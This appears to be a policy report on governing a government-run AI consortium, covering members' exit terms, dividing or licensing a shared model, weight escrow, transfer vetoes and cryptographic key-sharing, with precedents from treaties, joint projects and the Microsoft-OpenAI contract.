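An exit can also make the remaining group less careful, because a member that leaves over fears that the model is dangerous no longer votes for caution. In the earlier vote on a safety test, the median set the limit at a 2 per cent failure rate. Without D, which wanted the strictest limit, B and C hold exactly half of the remaining votes, and the members' tie-breaking rule decides between B's limit of 2 per cent and A's of 5 per cent.

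### Leaving and threatening to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members can respond when an organisation is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because an organisation listens more carefully to a member that might leave.

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) applies this idea to governments. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural body, and stopped funding them. It rejoined each after the organisation had changed. A could use the same tactic on its three partners, especially if it hosts the computers. D's threats to leave would carry less weight unless it supplied something the others could not replace.

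Powerful members can also leave to escape old terms. The United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which gave developing countries special benefits, and ratified the agreement that set up the World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept the new agreement as a package. A and B, which together hold 70 per cent of the votes, could similarly resign, found a new consortium and offer C and D worse terms. A ban on expulsion would not protect C and D against this.

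States regularly leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004. He distinguishes withdrawals from breaches, since a state that follows the withdrawal clause acts lawfully and in public, while a state that breaks a treaty often does so in secret. This difference matters for an AI consortium because the other members can prepare for a partner's announced departure, but not for a partner secretly copying the weights while it remains a member.

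Easy exit works like insurance for states deciding whether to join a treaty, so more of them sign, and they may accept deeper commitments. But after joining, members that expect their partners to quit have less reason to invest, and some will leave as soon as the treaty becomes inconvenient. In an AI consortium, a member could learn the training methods and then withdraw just before it had to help pay for the next training run.

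Some of the exit clauses that Helfer describes forbid leaving for a number of years, and others allow it only at fixed intervals. Fixed intervals would suit AI quite well if they matched the gaps between training runs. Most clauses do not require a state to give reasons for leaving, but those in arms-control treaties often do. A consortium should ask for reasons too, since a member may be leaving over a danger that the others have missed.

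Damage to reputation is only a modest deterrent to leaving. In a working paper, Schmidt finds that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. A government that expected to leave with a frontier model would probably accept that loss.

### When partners can divide an asset well

If the consortium dissolves, the members have to decide who gets the model. In *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) asked when partners can pass a jointly owned asset to whoever values it most without making any of them worse off for taking part. They assumed that each partner knows only its own valuation and can afford to buy out the others.

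A partner that expects to sell will exaggerate the asset's value, and one that expects to buy will understate it. A partner with a middling share does not know whether it will buy or sell, so it has less to gain from misstating the value. A partner that owns nearly everything will almost certainly sell. Efficient dissolution is therefore possible if no share is too large.

How large is too large depends on how valuations vary. If each partner's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, *n* partners with shares *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on can dissolve efficiently when

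*r*<sub>1</sub><sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup> + *r*<sub>2</sub><sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup> + … ≤ *n*/(*n* + 1).

For four members, the limit for efficient dissolution is 0.8. If A, B, C and D hold 45, 25, 20 and 10 per cent, their shares give about 0.67, so they could dissolve the consortium efficiently. If B, C and D held equal shares, A would need about 76 per cent before efficient dissolution became impossible.

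Cramton and colleagues also designed an auction that achieves this result. The highest bidder gets the asset, and each partner pays its own bid minus the average of the others' bids. With bids of $1,000 million, $800 million, $600 million and $400 million, the winner pays $400 million and the runner-up pays $133 million, while the third bidder receives $133 million and the lowest receives $400 million. If the shares are unequal, side payments before the auction compensate the larger owners. A government that finished second might find its payment hard to defend in parliament, because it would get nothing in return.

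The theory's results for unequal shares are encouraging, but it leaves out much of what makes AI difficult. It assumes that the partners' valuations are independent, although news that a model can find flaws in banking software would change every member's valuation at once. It also assumes that the losers do not care who wins, but B might pay a great deal to keep A from having sole possession of a powerful model, even if B had no use for it. Finally, it assumes that only one partner can have the asset, whereas four members could each take a copy of a model. They would then not need an auction, but there would be four versions of the model to develop separately and four places from which it could be stolen.

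### One names the price, the other chooses

Many business partners agree in advance on a simpler method, the buy-sell clause. One owner names a price, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. The owner who names the price has a reason to make it fair, because the other owner decides who buys and who sells.

Suppose A and B each own half of a model that both consider worth $800 million to a sole owner. If A names $400 million for a half, B does equally well by buying or selling. If A names $350 million, B buys and has a net $450 million after paying A, while A gets only $350 million. If A names $450 million, B sells, and A has a net $350 million after paying B. A therefore does best by naming the fair price of $400 million.

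The method works less well when the partners value the model differently and their valuations are private. Suppose the model is worth $1,000 million to A. A expects it to be worth much less to B, so it names a price of $400 million for a half. If the model is worth $900 million to B, B will buy, because buying leaves it with a net $500 million, compared with $400 million from selling. The model then goes to the partner that values it less. Cramton and colleagues point out that this happens whenever the chooser's valuation lies between the valuation implied by the offer and the true valuation of the partner who made it.

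Unequal wealth is a bigger problem. Suppose A, with 45 per cent of the consortium, uses such a clause against D, with 10 per cent. The model is worth $8 billion, but A names a price that values it at $2 billion. D would gain by buying A's share, which is worth $3.6 billion, for $900 million. If D cannot raise the money, it has to sell its own $800 million share for $200 million. Giving D a year to raise the money would help, but if A is the host state, it could still use export controls to stop the weights from leaving the country.

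The member that runs the data centres sees test results first. It may know that the next version is far better, so it can offer the others a price that looks generous to them. Many business contracts include "Texas shootout" clauses, under which one owner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at that price. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2010) notes that owners rarely trigger these clauses. In its model, a single owner would run the business better, but unequal information hinders negotiations, and the owners make simple offers to buy or to sell instead of using the clause.

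A buy-sell clause could still suit two members of similar size and wealth that both have the test results. For a consortium with one rich host and several smaller partners, an independent valuation would be fairer, even though the valuers would have few comparable sales to go by.

### Türkiye, Galileo and ITER

The experience of governments that have left shared technology projects suggests that a departing member should not expect its money back. Türkiye was one of nine partners in the American-led F-35 fighter aircraft programme. In July 2019, after Türkiye took delivery of a Russian air-defence system, the United States announced that it was removing Türkiye from the programme. Türkiye lost the aircraft it had ordered, its pilot training and its work making more than 900 parts. It said it had already paid about $1.4 billion, and recovering this became a separate dispute. Turkish manufacturers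 kept their skills and continued to supply parts for a time because the other partners could not replace them immediately. American officials expected to spend at least $500 million moving the work elsewhere.

The United Kingdom lost its place in Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, when it left the EU. It did not get back the roughly £1.2 billion it had put in. British phones can still use the open signal, which is free worldwide, but British companies lost the right to bid for the programme's sensitive work, and the armed forces lost the prospect of helping to run its encrypted signal. Britain could still negotiate access to that signal, but the government refused to let the armed forces depend on a system whose security it could not check. Because the satellites could not be copied, Britain could not leave with its own copy of the system. The government considered building one,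 at a likely cost of several billion pounds, but dropped the plan in 2020.

The United States left the ITER fusion project in the late 1990s, while the partners were still designing the reactor, because Congress refused to keep funding it. Its money had gone into research, so there was little to refund, and each partner was free to use the design at home. Europe, Japan and Russia went on to design a smaller reactor at roughly half the cost. The United States rejoined in 2003, before construction began. The 2006 ITER treaty made leaving much harder. No member may withdraw in the first ten years, the host may not withdraw at all, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost.

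In each case the departing member kept what its own engineers had learned, which would be a large part of an AI project's value. ITER's ban on withdrawal by the host is also worth copying, because the other members of an AI consortium may have no machines if the host leaves, whereas they have to adjust their votes if a member other than the host, such as D, leaves.

### The Intelsat clause and a treaty without one

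The permanent Intelsat agreement of 1971 let any member leave on three months' notice (*Article XVI*, copy from JAXA, the Japanese space agency). A departing member lost its votes as soon as the notice arrived. It owed nothing for later projects, but normally still had to pay its share of contracts that the organisation had specifically authorised before the notice.

Expulsion took longer. A signatory that broke the rules had three months to comply before the board could suspend its rights, and all the signatories then decided whether to treat it as having withdrawn. A signatory that was three months late with a capital payment lost its rights automatically, and faced removal if it still had not paid three months later. A suspended signatory kept all its obligations. The organisation always had to consider the accused member's side before removing it.

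The companion operating agreement, available from INTELSAT (2021), based the payment on the original cost of the organisation's assets minus depreciation and debts, adjusted if members had received too much or too little return on their capital. A departing member received its investment share of the result, less anything it owed. If the assets had cost $1,000 million, with $400 million of depreciation and $100 million of debts, a member with a 10 per cent share would have received $50 million. The organisation could spread the payment over the period in which the other members recovered their capital.

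When a member left, the remaining members' investment shares grew in proportion, as in the example of A, B, C and D. But the organisation recalculated the shares every March based on how much each member used the satellites, so one exit did not affect the balance of votes for long. A consortium that bases votes on past contributions has no such recalculation to correct the balance.

Valuing shares at cost suited satellites, which wear out at a fairly steady rate. An AI model that cost $1 billion to train could be worth $10 billion a year later, or almost nothing if a rival released a better one. If the model's value rose that much, D would receive far too little for its share, and the others would profit from expelling it. If the value collapsed, D would receive too much, and every member would want to leave before the rest.

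MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought has no withdrawal article. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from leaving such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Helfer reports that scholars still disagree about how widely this presumption against withdrawal applies. He also shows that it does not stop states that badly want to leave. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, although neither body had an exit clause. They returned within a few years, and all sides agreed to treat the absence as a pause in membership. Returning states have often paid part of the dues they had missed.

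The draft implies that a member that leaves would lose its supply of advanced chips, because only members may buy them. The draft's rules for outsiders would also apply to it, so it could keep some access and a share of the profits only if it did not start its own frontier project. These terms would make it hard for a small founder to leave, but they would restrain the United States much less, because it would have half of the project's computing power on its territory.

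The draft does not settle what would happen to a departing member's equity, the data centres on its territory or its encrypted part of the weights. Decrypting the weights takes six of the nine founders. If three left with their parts, all six remaining founders would have to agree to decrypt the stored copy, and if a fourth did the same, the remaining five could not decrypt it. Equity is easier to settle because the draft already lets companies own shares without votes, and a departing country could keep its investment on the same terms.

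### Terms that could work

A consortium could require six months' notice, or more if a training run is under way. As in Intelsat, a departing member should stop voting on future projects once it gives notice, because it will not bear the consequences. But it should keep its vote on anything that affects its own data or its people's access to the model. Otherwise, the other members could use the notice period to worsen its terms.

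The first two months of the notice period could be a cooling-off period, when the member may change its mind without penalty. States often regret leaving, and the other members will usually prefer keeping a partner to replacing one. A member should be able to reverse its withdrawal only once every few years, since otherwise it could resign before each important vote and bargain over its return. The members may also want to allow partial exits. Helfer (2010), in *Exiting Custom*, describes a presumption against leaving only part of a treaty, so if a member might want to quit the military work but stay in the medical work, the agreement has to allow it explicitly.

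Independent valuers could set D's compensation within limits the members had fixed in advance. D might receive between half and three times what it had contributed. Payment would be in instalments, so that D's departure did not drain the money for the next training run. The others would deduct D's share of earlier commitments. If they had approved a $600 million run before D gave notice, for example, D would owe $60 million. They should also deduct the value of anything D keeps, including continued access. A member expelled for a serious breach could receive the minimum, provided an arbitrator, not the majority, decided whether the breach had happened.

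The agreement needs a separate secrecy clause that still binds members after they leave. A state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for earlier violations, but its obligations normally end. Without this clause, D could lawfully publish the consortium's training methods the day after it left. The duty of secrecy should cover staff as well as governments, although engineers cannot forget what they know, and a ban on working elsewhere would make them harder to recruit. A limit of two or three years might be enough, because methods quickly become outdated.

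When a member leaves, the remaining members should replace their keys. Suppose A, B, C and D each hold a key, and any three keys can unlock the stored weights. After D leaves, A, B and C would all have to agree to unlock them, unless they issued new keys that any two of them could use. They should also encrypt the weights again and destroy the old encrypted files, because otherwise D's old key would still work with two others. The data centres would have to stop counting D's signals in any shared kill switch. New keys can't stop D from using an unencrypted copy it has already made, so the consortium should end D's direct access to the weights on the day D gives notice. It should let D's hospitals keep using the model through the host until D leaves.

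## Selling, licensing and escrow

A member that wants to leave may be able to sell its share instead of asking the others for compensation. This saves the others money, but they could end up with a partner they would not have chosen. Members may also want to give outsiders something other than a share. For example, D might let a neighbouring country's hospitals use the model, or give a copy to a company that serves those hospitals.

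The agreement needs separate rules for shares, licences and weights, because the consortium can control some of these transfers better than others. A share carries votes, income and the duty to pay part of the bills. If a member sells its share to an outsider without permission, the others can refuse to count the buyer's votes. A licence is permission to use the model for stated purposes, and the consortium can cancel it if the user breaks the terms. The consortium loses control of the weights once it hands them over, so buying a share should not automatically entitle the buyer to a copy.

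### Selling a share

Shareholder agreements often give owners a consent right, which lets them reject a buyer when another owner wants to sell its stake. If a seller needed everyone's consent, any one owner could reject every outsider and then offer the seller a low price itself. The agreement should therefore list acceptable reasons for refusing, such as the buyer owning a rival laboratory, and treat silence after sixty days as consent.

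Under a right of first refusal, D finds a buyer and then has to offer its share to the other members on the same terms. If E has offered $800 million, B can buy the share instead by paying the same amount. This protects D's price better than a consent right does. But outsiders may not want to spend months studying a purchase that a member can take from them at the end, so D may get fewer offers.

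A tag-along clause protects small owners when a large one sells by letting them join the sale at the same price. Suppose E offers a high price for A's 45 per cent stake. If B, C and D all join in full, E still buys 45 percentage points in total, but buys 45 per cent of each member's holding: 20.25 points from A, 11.25 from B, 9 from C and 4.5 from D.

A drag-along clause lets a large majority sell the whole business and force the remaining owners to sell at the same price, which is useful when a buyer does not want reluctant partners. It suits governments badly because a member forced to sell could lose a service it relies on. If members A and B, with 70 per cent between them, could force C to sell, C would be paid but might lose a model that its ministries use every day. A consortium could leave the clause out, or require the buyer to keep serving former members for several years.

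Rights of first refusal often cover only sales to outsiders. That would be a mistake here, because the most important buyer for D's 10 per cent is A, which is already a member.

| Buyer of D's share | New votes | Who can decide ordinary business | Who can reach two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A 55, B 25, C 20 | A alone | A with B or C |
| B | A 45, B 35, C 20 | Any two members | A with B |
| C | A 45, B 25, C 30 | Any two members | A with B or C |
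| B and C, half each | A 45, B 30, C 25 | Any two members | A with B or C |
| E, an outsider | A 45, B 25, C 20, E 10 | A with any other member, or B, C and E | A with B, or A with C and E |

If B buys D's share, C gains influence over ordinary business without paying anything. But C loses all its influence over decisions that need a two-thirds majority, because A and B then have 80 per cent between them, while A and C have only 65. C would do better to buy half of D's share, if it can afford to.

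A can probably outbid both B and C. If the income from D's share is worth $800 million, A might offer $1.2 billion because it also wants control, and B and C would have to match that price to keep the share from A. Limiting each member to 49 of the 100 votes would cost B and C nothing. A could still buy D's share for the income, but it would need another member's support to win a vote. The rules would have to require more than half of all 100 votes, because if only the votes cast counted, A's 49 would beat the 45 that B and C hold together.

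A member company can also be bought without its share in the consortium being sold. If D were a company and A bought it, A would control 55 votes, although D would still hold its 10 per cent. The agreement should treat a change of control over a member as a sale.

### Hosted access and delivered copies

If D's neighbours use the model through a data centre, the operator can close their account or refuse particular requests, such as those from insurers, but it can't do either once it has delivered the weights. Protocol Learning's credentials are meant to save users from having to choose between hosting and delivery.

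A licence still has some uses after the consortium delivers a copy of the model. When the term ends, continued use becomes unlawful, and a bank or a listed company would probably stop using it. The consortium can claim damages, or ask a court to stop anyone who openly sells services based on the copy. It can also require the user to keep records, admit auditors and ask permission before passing the copy on. These terms work fairly well against a business with assets and a reputation to lose, but they do little against an intelligence service, which can use the model in secret and may be immune from foreign courts.

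A licence mainly binds the people who accept it. If a licensee's copy leaks and a stranger downloads it, the stranger has not agreed to the licence, so the consortium would have to rely on other law. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training process produces them rather than a human author. Trade-secret law may help at first, but that protection ends once the secret is widely known.

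The members also have to agree on who may sell licences and who keeps the fees. Bluemke and colleagues point out that contributors who pool data, computing power or staff may want to share the profits from later sales. If D could license the model alone and keep the fee, it would be selling something built mostly from the others' contributions. It would be simpler for the consortium to grant every outside licence itself and divide the income.

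### The licence for BLOOM

The researchers who developed the language model BLOOM released its 176 billion weights to everyone in July 2022 and relied on a licence to prevent misuse. More than 1,000 of them worked on it through BigScience, a research workshop that the company Hugging Face organised with French public bodies. They trained the model on a public supercomputer near Paris.

BigScience wrote a Responsible AI License (RAIL) for BLOOM. Anyone may download the model, alter it and sell services based on it, but not for thirteen listed purposes. These include giving medical advice, predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, must impose the same restrictions on the next user. By its terms, the licence also covers distillation, which here means training another model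 on BLOOM's answers to imitate it.

BigScience's developers reserved a right in the licence to restrict misuse remotely, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But a downloaded copy contains nothing that would let the developers switch it off. It is also unclear who would sue to enforce the licence, because BigScience never became a legal entity and its contributors worked for hundreds of institutions. Nobody appears to have sued under it.

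The restrictions in BigScience's license probably influence companies with cautious lawyers much more than people who intend harm. That may be good enough for an open scientific project that wanted people everywhere to have its model. A closed consortium that licensed a few copies would also need to name one body that can sue, choose the court or arbitrator in advance, and ask governments that receive copies to waive their immunity.

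### Detecting unauthorised copies

To enforce a licence, the consortium has to be able to detect violations. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) proposes hiding fingerprints in the model's weights. A fingerprint is a secret question paired with an unusual answer, and the owner trains the model on thousands of these pairs before delivering it. If an online service later gives the unusual answer to a secret question, it is almost certainly running that model. The owner can give each recipient's copy different fingerprints, which would show whose copy the service is running.

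Under their scheme, a host that receives the weights pays a deposit. It must get signed permission from a central platform for every request it answers, so the owners can count and charge for the requests. Testers pose as ordinary users and ask the secret questions. If the host gives a telltale answer and has no permission for that request, it loses its deposit.

Each fingerprint works only once, because the host can remove it after seeing the question, so the owner needs many. If a host answers one request in a hundred without permission, the owner has a 63 per cent chance of catching it with 100 tests (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) and a 95 per cent chance with 300. According to Oh and colleagues, existing methods could add at most 100 fingerprints, while theirs can add tens of thousands without much harm to the model.

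The answers are hard to choose. An ordinary answer proves nothing, because other models might give it too, but training a model on thousands of very strange answers makes it worse at other tasks. Oh and colleagues choose answers that are just slightly too unlikely for the model to give without that training. About 4,000 of these fingerprints survived further training, which a host might use to erase them. Fewer than 100 survived when the researchers used pairs of random English phrases instead.

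The team works for Sentient, which runs the platform, so it has an interest in the method's success. Fingerprints can reveal a breach only after it has happened, and only if a tester can put questions to the copy, so they would not expose a copy that an army ran on a closed network. The permission system would also require a licensee such as a hospital to send every request to the platform, and the model would not work properly when the platform was down. The hospital would lose much of the independence it wanted a copy for.

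### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI is probably the best-documented division of rights over frontier models, although the companies have published only summaries of it. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. It owns shares in the company, holds a licence to its technology and runs its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

Microsoft (2025) summarised the terms it agreed with OpenAI in October of that year. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was about 27 per cent, worth roughly $135 billion. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products was separate, and nothing in the summary makes it depend on the stake. The licence ran through 2032 and included models and products built after OpenAI reached AGI, provided there were suitable safeguards. Until AGI, the licence was exclusive, and OpenAI could offer developers access to its models only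 through Azure. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, from Microsoft's results call that month, adds that this exclusivity would end in 2030 if AGI had not arrived by then.

OpenAI and Microsoft treated know-how differently from the models themselves. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when a panel of experts verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to the weights, the design of the models and the code for running and fine-tuning them, because these did not count as research. But models that OpenAI intended only for internal use did count. After AGI was verified, OpenAI could therefore have kept its best models from Microsoft by using them only internally.

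Microsoft could also try to build AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI had been declared, thresholds on computing power would apply, set well above what was then used to train leading models. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services in return for more freedom to work with others. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

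*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) uses public statements to trace the role of AGI in the companies' contract. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is hard to apply in a contract. According to press reports that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement instead treated OpenAI as having reached AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

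The October 2025 terms between OpenAI and Microsoft required an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This was a sensible check, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early. A verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. But the companies did not publish who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would accept, and the panel apparently had no power to act until OpenAI made a declaration.

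When OpenAI announced new partners, including Amazon, in February 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the terms between them, including the definition of AGI, had not changed. The companies appear to have announced only one amendment in 2026, on 27 April, six months after the October agreement. The table combines the new terms that Microsoft (2026) published with details from The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

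| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Research methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | OpenAI is ending transfers, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products |
| Hosting | Developer access on Azure only, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud, but normally Azure first |
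| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until verified AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20 per cent of its revenue from selling ChatGPT access on its own servers | None |

The Irish Times reports that Microsoft and OpenAI scrapped the AGI clause. Willison concludes the same from the new wording, under which OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The newspaper also reports that Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence after 2032, but the companies themselves say the licence runs through 2032, and their statement is probably more reliable.

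Exclusivity had become difficult to maintain. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The Irish Times mentions earlier reports that Microsoft was considering legal action over the Amazon deal. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that the company had given up exclusivity in return for certainty. Both companies also had much to lose from a dispute. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total.

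Fixed dates leave less to argue about than a declaration of AGI, but they stay the same even if a system gains an unexpected capability. A consortium could use dates to decide when payments and exclusive rights end, and ask an expert panel only whether a new capability calls for stricter safeguards. The experts would be under less pressure if billions of dollars did not depend on their answer.

The published terms do not settle what happens to the weights in Microsoft's data centres when the licence ends. If Microsoft has to delete them, OpenAI will have as much trouble verifying the deletion as any other owner would. Models age quickly, so an old one kept by Microsoft may not matter much by the mid-2030s. A consortium should still cover the end of the licence in its contract, especially if the licensee can alter the model and run it on its own machines.

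### Software escrow, step by step

Microsoft can rely on its licence partly because it runs OpenAI's models itself. A small member that uses a model in someone else's data centre has no such protection. Software buyers with a similar problem often use escrow, in which a neutral agent keeps a copy of a program in case the supplier fails.

1. **Deposit.** The supplier gives the agent the source code and instructions for building the program. It should send a new deposit after each major update.
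2. **Verification.** The agent checks that the files are complete and readable. For a higher fee, it also builds the program and tests it.
3. **Release event.** The contract lists the events that entitle the customer to the code, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or its failure to maintain the program. When the customer claims that one has occurred, the agent notifies the supplier.
4. **Dispute.** If the supplier does not object within a set time, often a couple of weeks, the agent hands over the code. If it does object, the agent waits until the parties agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

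After the code is released from escrow, the customer may normally use it only to keep its own system running. If the licensor goes bankrupt, an administrator may try to cancel the contract. In the United States, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code generally lets the customer keep its licence and its rights under a related escrow agreement.

### What changes when the deposit is a model

The deposit has to contain more than the weights. The parts of OpenAI's technology that Microsoft kept in October 2025 make a good checklist: the weights, the design of the model, and the code for running and fine-tuning it. The escrow agent would also need the filters that screen out dangerous requests, because without them D would receive a less safe system than the one it had been using.

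Verifying the deposit matters more than usual because a supplier could deposit a weaker model that looked much the same. Bluemke and colleagues call this the edit problem, in which a recipient cannot tell whether the holder altered something before sending it. The escrow agent could ask the deposited model and the live model the same few hundred secret questions and compare the answers. It should repeat the test after each update.

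Deposited copies soon become outdated. If A deposits a new version every six months, the agent's copy is three months old on average, and a two-month dispute would make it five months old by the time D received it. D could not train a successor, so its copy would keep falling further behind. The members could require a deposit with every new release, but each delivery would give thieves another chance to steal a copy.

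D also needs chips to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so D would need thirteen just to hold a one-terabyte model, and many more to serve a national health system. Few hospitals could find that many at short notice during a crisis, so D should reserve computing power in advance and rehearse the switch.

The most serious difference from software escrow is that nobody can undo a release of model weights. If an agent wrongly hands over the source code for payroll software, a court can order the customer to return it and pay damages, and the harm is usually small. Wrongly releasing a frontier model could permanently give a dangerous system to D, or to anyone who stole it from D. A software escrow agent releases the deposit if the supplier doesn't object, but an arbitrator should have to approve any release of weights, even if nobody objects.

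That would take time, and D's hospitals could not wait for months. Meanwhile, the agent could run the deposited model for them in its own data centre. In many cases this might be all D needed, and nobody would have to hand over the weights. But the agent would then be a second host, exposed to theft and to interference by its own government. It could encrypt the stored copies and leave the key with the arbitrators, so that neither could release a copy alone. The machines running the model would still need decrypted weights.

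The members also have to choose carefully which events trigger a release. D's main fear may be that A's government cuts off foreigners, as Washington did in June 2026. A would reply that it had broken no promise, so the contract should cover loss of service from any cause. The eighteen-day Fable 5 suspension would not have triggered a thirty-day limit, while an ordinary breakdown might trigger a three-day one. It would make sense to start the temporary service after a few days and consider releasing the weights only after several months. The deposit would have to be abroad already, since export controls could stop A from sending it once a dispute had begun.

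### Government vetoes over transfer

Governments that build military or nuclear technology together have long argued about who may transfer it to others. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain jointly produce the Eurofighter Typhoon. Each makes parts that the others need, so any of them can stop an export by refusing a licence for its own parts.

In March 2018, Britain and Saudi Arabia signed a preliminary agreement for 48 more of these aircraft. Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October, and it opposed the sale until January 2024. It also held up a sale to Türkiye until July 2025. Britain and Türkiye signed a contract for 20 aircraft three months later.

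The German veto was costly for British factories, but without it Germany would have shared responsibility for what the customer did with the aircraft. The veto was effective because nobody can complete a Typhoon without the German parts, and customers need spares for decades. A delivered copy of an AI model needs no spare parts, so a partner in an AI consortium would not have this leverage after delivery. D would have to give or refuse its consent before anyone handed over the weights.

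France and Germany agreed in 2019 to limit vetoes of this kind. For joint programmes, a partner should object only if an export threatens its direct interests or national security. For other exports, a government generally may not object if its companies supply less than 20 per cent of the value. A similar threshold would take away D's veto, although D's contribution, such as its patient records, might be small but very sensitive. A consortium could instead require D's consent whenever a transfer included something trained on D's data.

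The Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed in 1970, separates the right to approve technology transfers from ownership. It governs Urenco, which enriches uranium with centrifuges that can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies own the rest. A joint committee of the three governments supervises transfers of the technology and has to agree unanimously, so the German government has a veto without owning any shares. Britain announced in 2013 that it wanted to sell its third, which also required talks with the other governments, and still had not sold it ten years later.

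Urenco's owners also supplied centrifuges without revealing how they work. Under a further treaty in 2005, France joined the business that makes them. The French enrichment plant received the centrifuges as "black boxes", which its operator could run but not open. An AI consortium could try something similar with sealed servers, which would let a licensee run a model in its own building without seeing the weights.

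The governments can veto only the transfers they are asked to approve. In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked on the centrifuge project for a Dutch subcontractor and took designs back to Pakistan, which used them to produce material for nuclear weapons. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

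## Whether the members' control can be complete

Urenco's governments could block only the transfers submitted to them for approval, and Khan never sought their approval. An AI consortium could try to do better by making it technically impossible for any member to run or copy the model without the others. Cryptography can achieve this while the model is in storage, but it is much harder while the model is in use. No technical control can stop engineers from sharing what they remember.

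### Splitting a key among the members

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard threshold scheme in *How to Share a Secret*. It works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it.

1. A dealer picks a random number, 3, and forms the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the line's value at *x* = 0. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.
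2. The dealer gives A the value at *x* = 1, which is 10. B gets the value at *x* = 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11. C gets the value at *x* = 3, which is 16, or 5 modulo 11.
3. To recover the secret, A and B compare their shares. The line goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11. One step back from A's share gives 10 − 3 = 7.

B and C can do the same. Their shares are one step apart and differ by 3, so two steps back from B's share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. A and C can also do it. Their shares are two steps apart and differ by −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the line rises by 3 per step and one step back from A's share gives 10 − 3 = 7.

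A single share reveals nothing about the secret. A knows that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1, but exactly one such line exists for each possible secret from 0 to 10, so more computing power would not help A guess. For a threshold of *k* members, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, which takes *k* points to determine.

The members would normally encrypt the weights and split the key in this way. Each share is as large as the secret, so splitting a key of a few dozen bytes is more practical than splitting the weights themselves. A dealer who splits the key and hands out the shares is a weakness, because the dealer knows the whole key. The members can avoid this by creating the key jointly, so that none of them ever sees all of it.

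Splitting the decryption key among the members protects the weights only while they are encrypted. To run the model, somebody has to combine the shares and decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the machines can then copy them without needing the shares again. A newly trained model also starts out unencrypted, so the other members have to trust that the operator encrypted it and deleted every other copy.

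### Running a model that nobody has decrypted

Secure multi-party computation lets several computers run a program together while each sees only meaningless fragments of the data. Bluemke and colleagues suggest using it to govern a model jointly, because it backs the threat of legal action with cryptographic limits. No member would have the weights, even while the model was running.

Suppose one weight in the model is 7 and the user's input is 5. The first server holds 3 and 1, and the second holds 4 and 4, so that 3 + 4 = 7 and 1 + 4 = 5. (Real systems use random remainders, so that a fragment gives nothing away.) Adding the weight and the input is easy. Each server adds its own two numbers, giving 4 and 8, which together make 12. Multiplying is harder:

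7 × 5 = (3 + 4) × (1 + 4) = 3×1 + 4×4 + 3×4 + 4×1.

Each server can compute one of the first two products alone, but the last two combine numbers from different servers, so the servers have to exchange disguised messages. A large language model needs billions of multiplications for every token it produces, and the steps between them, such as turning scores into probabilities, usually slow the servers down even more.

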